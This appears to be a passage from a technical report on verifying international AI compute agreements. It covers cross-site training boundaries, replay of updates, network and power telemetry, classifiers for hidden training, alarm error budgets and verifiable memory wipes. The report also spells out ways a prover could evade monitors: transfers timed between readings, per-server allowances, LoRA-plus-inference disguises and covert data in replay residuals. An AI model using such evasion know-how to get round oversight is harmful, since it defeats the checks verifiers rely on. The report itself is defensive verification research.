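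Matching hashes can't show that B was the only recipient, because a splitter on the fibre would copy the data without changing it. This is Cankaya's second worry, and it is harder to resolve than bandwidth. In Reddy's model of a long link, an amplifier boosts the light every 80 kilometres, so a 1,000-kilometre route would have about a dozen amplifiers. A splitter could be attached at any of them, and inspectors could hardly guard the whole cable.

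Encryption could make such a copy useless if neither side held all the keys. The verifier's device at A would encrypt the data, and the prover's device would encrypt the result. Each side's device at B would then remove its own layer, in reverse order. A prover who diverted a copy to a hidden site would lack the verifier's key, and a verifier who tapped the cable would lack the prover's. Both devices would still need the cross-checks that Cankaya and colleagues designed for the boundary gateway, because the verifier's device would handle unencrypted weights.

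Matching hashes also don't show what the data is. If A and B are secretly training a second model, A could put part of that model's update into the space reserved for the declared one. B would receive it intact and the hashes would match. They would also match if A had sent a stolen file, because the hash is computed from whatever bytes A chose to send.

The substitution might not harm the declared model enough to be noticeable. In Reddy's test on the language model, random noise as strong as the update made no clear difference during the first few hundred exchanges. The run was small and far from finished, but it suggests that a verifier can't treat a normal-looking training curve as evidence that the updates were genuine.

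### One boundary around all the sites

The verifier could instead treat all the sites and the links between them as one closed box and apply the accounting equation to the whole group. Traffic between A and B would then no longer appear in the equation, just as traffic between two racks in one building doesn't. The sites could exchange gradients at every step, and the verifier would have to explain only the answers, reports and finished models that left the group.

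If the equation balances, the group as a whole has sent out nothing beyond what its inputs and declared contents account for. This holds only if the links are inside the joint boundary, which still depends on the paired hashes and the double encryption. The hashes show that nothing was added or lost between the gateways, and the encryption makes copies unreadable.

A larger boundary also leaves more room for hidden work. One per cent of the Atlanta site's estimated capacity equals about 7,700 H100s, which in 100 days could perform five times as many operations as the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If each site has its own boundary, a secret job spread over two sites has to pass its updates through a link whose contents the verifier can challenge. A joint boundary with no checks on the link lets the job use both sites freely, so the verifier has to find it by accounting for processor time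 or by sampling.

The group's membership may also change during a run. Google's team tested a run that started with four learners and borrowed up to twelve more when spare processors became available. With the most borrowed capacity, the run took 62 per cent of the usual time. Under a joint boundary, each borrowed site would need gateways before it joined. When it left, it would still hold a recent copy of the model, so the verifier would have to either confirm that the operator had wiped the site's memory and storage or keep monitoring the site.

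### Explaining the updates themselves

To explain an update, the verifier has to replay the training that produced it, starting from a checkpoint. The paired record supplies the updates that arrived from other sites, so the verifier can check one site without rerunning the others.

A Decoupled DiLoCo training run can be reproduced bit for bit by following a recorded "event tape", even though the set of learners that contribute to each exchange depends on network delays and breakdowns. The tape, which the team created for its own debugging, logs which learners took part in each exchange, how many tokens each had processed and when each update took effect. This is encouraging evidence for verification, although the developer was replaying its own run on its own software, which is much easier than satisfying a rival with separate equipment.

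A dishonest prover has some choice over what the tape records, because it could drop a learner on purpose and blame the network. With eight learners, the choice of which ones take part can carry at most about 8 bits per exchange, or less than one bit per second if exchanges happen every ten seconds. That is enough to send the result of a secret experiment but far too little to send a training update.

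Small uncertainties in the values matter much more because there are so many values. Suppose replay determines 99 of every 100 values exactly and leaves two possibilities for the other. The average is then 0.01 undetermined bits per value. Nobody has measured this figure for a real multi-site run.

> 671 billion values × 0.01 bits ≈ 6.7 gigabits, or 840 megabytes, per update

| Interval between full exchanges | Residual | Time to send one terabyte |
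|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 670 megabits per second | 3.3 hours |
| 24 steps | 28 megabits per second | 3.3 days |
| 500 steps | 1.3 megabits per second | 69 days |

At the 24-step interval, the residual is close to the 40 megabits a second that Cankaya and colleagues estimated for all the answers from a data centre with 200,000 processors. Under a joint boundary, data sent within this residual would reach only another monitored site, so it wouldn't be a leak, but it could still be used to coordinate hidden work. At 4 bits per weight, an update to a secret model with 8 billion weights would be 4 gigabytes and take about 19 minutes to send at 28 megabits a second.

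Less frequent exchanges reduce the residual per second but make it harder for an inexact replay to match the original, because small differences can grow over more steps. Sending coarser values should help. If the replay's error were a thousandth of the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values, only about two values in 1,000 would be close enough to a rounding boundary that they might round differently in the replay.

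A gateway could also add noise to the updates, much as Cankaya and colleagues proposed adding noise to a model's token scores. On Reddy's tiny network, noise with a fiftieth of the update's power raised the final error by about 1 per cent, so training might tolerate enough noise to hide much smaller rounding differences. The prover must not learn the noise values, because a receiving site that knew them could subtract them. All the sites should also receive the same noisy copy. When each site in Reddy's simulation received a differently corrupted copy, the sites' models diverged, and the increase in error grew from 0.8 per cent after 40 exchanges to nearly 29 per cent after 640.

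## What would have to be measured: from operators' counters to tamper-resistant records

Data-centre operators already measure their networks and processors to bill customers and find faults. A verifier could use some of these measurements without installing anything new. But they come from the prover's own machines, and the most common ones leave out much of the traffic between AI processors.

### What operators' counters record

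A byte counter keeps a running total of the data a network card has sent or received. AWS's *Monitor an Elastic Fabric Adapter on Amazon EC2* describes such counters for a fast network card in Amazon's cloud, which start from zero when a machine starts or its driver resets. Subtracting one reading from the next gives the volume in between, but not what the data was or where it went. Packet counters add the number of packets the data was split into, so their average size can be calculated. A verifier would also need a record of every reset, since a reset erases the count of anything sent since the last reading.

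Flow records also include addresses. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record normally covers the traffic between two addresses and ports during a fixed period. AWS's sample record for the fast network card lists the two hardware addresses, the start and end times, and a total of 9 packets and 5,689 bytes. The ports and protocol are blank. A verifier could tell from this record that two machines had communicated, but not which program was responsible.

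Utilisation counters measure how busy the parts of a processor are. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States* assigns heavy use of a processor's matrix-multiplication circuits to a single category that covers both training and large-scale inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, found a similar overlap. Of the 286 non-training configurations they ran on an H100, 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. A verifier therefore needs to know how activity changes over time, as well as how high it is.

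### Transfers that bypass the operating system

In ordinary networking, a server's operating system handles every packet and can count it. AI servers often use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead, in which network cards move data directly between machines' memories. NVIDIA's *RDMA over Converged Ethernet* notes that the standard Ethernet counters don't include this traffic, because the card handles it entirely in hardware. The card has separate counters for RDMA, so a monitor that read only the standard ones could report a nearly idle link while the processors exchanged gradients at full speed.

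The July 2026 test of bandwidth limits avoided this problem because its two servers used plain Ethernet, without direct transfers between the processors' memories. In a production cluster, a similar monitor would have to read the RDMA counters too.

Capturing the contents of traffic is harder than counting bytes. Avesani and colleagues point out that standard packet tools can often capture RDMA traffic on Ethernet, because it travels inside ordinary internet packets. This works well from a tap on the cable, but a program on the server needs a special feature of the network card to do it. NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* says that turning this feature on can slow the traffic down.

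In the newest systems, AI processors start transfers without the server's main processor. Baydamirli and Unat (2026), in *SigmaTrace*, explain that software on the server can't observe these transfers, and that manufacturers' profiling tools report only totals for each network card. Their tool intercepts the signal that starts each transfer on the card and logs the transfer's details. In one test, it showed that some servers were sending more than twice as much data as others. The tool works well for an operator looking for a bottleneck, but it would be less useful to a rival state, because it runs on the prover's machines and the prover could edit its log.

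### Telling training from inference

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records of their customers' computing and help regulators check them. Seferis and Fist (2026) explain in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that the companies already collect most of the necessary data, such as the hardware a customer rents, the traffic between servers and the energy used. The proposal concerned customers, who can't alter the cloud company's records, but under a treaty the prover may be the company itself, which could alter them.

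Seferis and Fist turn these data into a simple rule with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. The rule classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds. If it exceeds only one or two, the job is "potentially training" and goes to an inspector. A further step adds up each customer's jobs to catch training runs split into smaller pieces. Seferis and Fist argue that a cheater can add activity, such as fake internet traffic, but can't remove the arithmetic that training needs.

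Seferis and Fist's argument is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the rule would produce many false alarms. A single GB300 rack running at its rated speed would reach their suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, whatever it was doing. They accept unnecessary inspections because so few companies can afford frontier training. The one failure they identify is training that needs almost no communication between groups. The experiments they cite trained models with up to about a billion weights, and Google has since trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions.

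Rahman and Tajdari tested a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on real telemetry. They took nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from nine types of NVIDIA processor during 1,404 runs. The classifier correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second recordings as training or not.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. Its average accuracy against new types of disguise was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included attackers who knew how the classifier worked. The hardest disguise mixed small LoRA updates with large amounts of inference, and the classifier recognised only 42.6 per cent of it. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that was spread over several processors. That is encouraging, since large runs need many processors,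 but no test used more than eight in one server.

False alarms would be a problem at a larger scale. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. In a cluster of 100,000 processors all serving customers, about 3,000 would look like training at any moment. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from random errors, but a non-training job that resembles training would keep triggering them.

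Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to be the hardest signal to disguise, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. But an inference service can use as much energy as training by processing three times as many tokens, so energy measurements would be more useful to a verifier who also had the boundary record and could count the tokens.

Even a perfect classifier would miss the large part of reinforcement learning that is ordinary inference.

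### Readings the prover can't rewrite

These results assume that the readings are genuine. The prover's software collects them, so it could invent values or replay old ones from an approved job. Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would have to prevent software from altering the readings, sign them in a way that exposes replays, and prove that the approved monitoring program is running. A regulator could reasonably rely on a chip maker for this, but two rival states might not agree on which maker to trust.

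Measuring power outside the machine can check the machine's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari attached a smart plug to a desktop computer during 49 jobs. They subtracted the AI processor's reported power from the plug's reading and found that the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific jobs. Some disguises made the main processor work hard, which raised this to between 180 and 230 watts. The AI processor's own readings did not show this increase.

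Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways of disguising training that were absent from that data. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. Under the fourth, another mixture of LoRA and inference, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model.

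Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised this to at least 98 per cent. Because the rule was designed for that disguise, the result is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle a new one. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector designed to flag anything other than declared work. It was trained only on declared work, so it needs no examples of cheating. In a test on one H200 with a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 processors would produce about three false alarms a second.

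The detector also depends on clean reference recordings. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely, and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem. A verifier would therefore have to control what the processor runs during the reference recordings.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) uses timing and memory behaviour to estimate whether a processor is busy, without trusting the machine or its firmware. These signs are statistical and would have to supplement other evidence.

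### What each claim needs

A prover might claim that the record of a cluster's traffic is complete, that the traffic is bounded, or that it is explained. Each claim needs different evidence. The table also includes two claims about the inside of the cluster, because the boundary record can't establish them.

| Claim | Measurements and records needed | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete | Inventory of every link and port, including management ports; physical inspection; sensors for radio and power-line leaks | The site's layout and the number and type of machines |
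| The traffic is bounded | Trusted byte counters in both directions on every link, or an enforced cap | How busy the cluster is at different times |
| The traffic is explained | Timestamped hashes; the data behind them; model and software versions; random seeds; batch records | The timing and size of messages, and how many requests the cluster processes together; the contents stay in the sealed checking system |
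| The processors did no undeclared work | Power or current readings; clean reference recordings; replays that measure how much processor time declared jobs need | The type and timing of the work, and possibly details of the model |
| The cluster started with nothing undeclared in memory | A supervised wipe; hashes of everything the prover loads afterwards | The amount and speed of the memory, and which approved files the prover uses |

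Operators' existing telemetry helps most with the volume bound, once the verifier can trust the counters. It does little for completeness, because a cable without a counter won't appear in a list of counters.

Electrical current readings carry the greatest privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 samples, or about 39,000 a second. An agreement could therefore specify a much slower probe, though someone would have to test how much private information it still captured.

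### An error budget for one alarm

The monitor that Sarbakysh and Moskvin built took a reading every 15 seconds and raised an alarm above 1 megabyte a second or 2 gigabytes an hour. A prover who stayed just below the hourly limit would need about three weeks to move a one-terabyte model:

> 1,000 gigabytes ÷ 2 gigabytes per hour = 500 hours ≈ 21 days

That is about 0.56 megabytes a second, so the other alarm would not go off either. The table compares this with other ways data could get past the same monitor on a 100-gigabit link.

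| Source of error | Data that could pass | Time to move one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic just below the hourly alarm | 2 gigabytes an hour | 3 weeks |
| The same alarm applied separately to 32 servers | 64 gigabytes an hour | 16 hours |
| A 1 per cent error in accounting for a 256-processor unit's answers | 3.5 gigabytes an hour | 12 days |
| Full-speed transfer that sets off the alarm but continues | 188 gigabytes between readings | 80 seconds |

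Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that a prover could time transfers to fall between readings. At full speed, 2 gigabytes would take 0.16 seconds. Such a burst would escape a monitor that checks the momentary speed every 15 seconds, but not one that subtracts each running total from the next, because the total includes the burst. With running totals, sending more than 15 megabytes in one interval would push the average above 1 megabyte a second and set off the alarm.

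The last row is more serious because the whole model could have left the cluster before anyone responded to an alarm. Taking a reading every second would cut the amount that could pass between readings to 12.5 gigabytes, but a cap would prevent the full-speed transfer.

The limit has to apply to the whole boundary. If every server has its own allowance, the total grows with the size of the cluster, as the second row shows.

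On a busy outside link, the verifier would also have to separate explained traffic from the rest. The 256-processor unit described earlier sends about 350 gigabytes of answers an hour, so legitimate traffic would set off a 2-gigabyte alarm within seconds. The verifier could subtract the answers it had explained and apply the alarm to the remainder. But overestimating the explained traffic by 1 per cent would hide about 3.5 gigabytes an hour, more than enough to set off the alarm.

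### What was in memory at the start

A perfect record that begins today doesn't show what the prover loaded yesterday. If an undeclared model is already in memory, the cluster can run it without any new incoming traffic. Wiping the memory gives the accounting a known starting point, and repeating the wipe limits how much undeclared data can build up:

> undeclared data ≤ data the last wipe missed + (undetected incoming traffic × time since the wipe)

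If 2 gigabytes an hour could enter undetected, a weekly wipe would limit the build-up to 336 gigabytes and a daily wipe to 48, plus whatever the wipes missed. A one-terabyte model could never arrive in full, but one small enough to fit within the limit could.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports Amodo Design's first tests of a wipe that the verifier can check without trusting the prover's hardware. As in the wipe that Clymer proposed, the prover fills the memory with data calculated from a seed, and the verifier checks random locations. Each value depends on a long chain of earlier ones, so a prover who had kept something else in a location would have to recalculate the missing value before the deadline.

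Amodo Design allows one millisecond for a reply. In that time, the server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes, but it would need at least 65,536 to replace a missing value. The margin is only a factor of 1.6, so a prover with a hidden chip that hashed faster might be able to cheat. A shorter deadline would widen the margin, and Amodo Design considers a millisecond generous.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Amodo Design estimates that wiping the working memory of one GB200 server would take 43 minutes. Wiping 15 terabytes of storage as well would raise the total to about 24 hours, because the test drive slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took more than an hour and a half to fill one terabyte. Both estimates scale up results from smaller equipment, and nobody has yet timed the procedure on a GB200. Writing to several drives at once might shorten the storage step.

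The prover also has to wipe everything at the same time, or it could move hidden data from one machine to another. Network switches have memory too, and the tests didn't cover them. The wiping program itself also takes up some memory. Amodo Design expects to keep this below one gigabyte, but 1,000 servers that each kept that much could together hold a one-terabyte model in pieces.

A 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3 per cent of a server's time, and a 24-hour wipe every week would take up 14 per cent. Both are far less frequent than the wipe every few minutes that Clymer suggested for slowing reinforcement learning. Amodo Design plans to study data centres that keep the drives outside the servers, so that the regular wipe would cover only working memory. Every model would then have to reach the servers over the storage network, where a tap could hash it before the processors used it.
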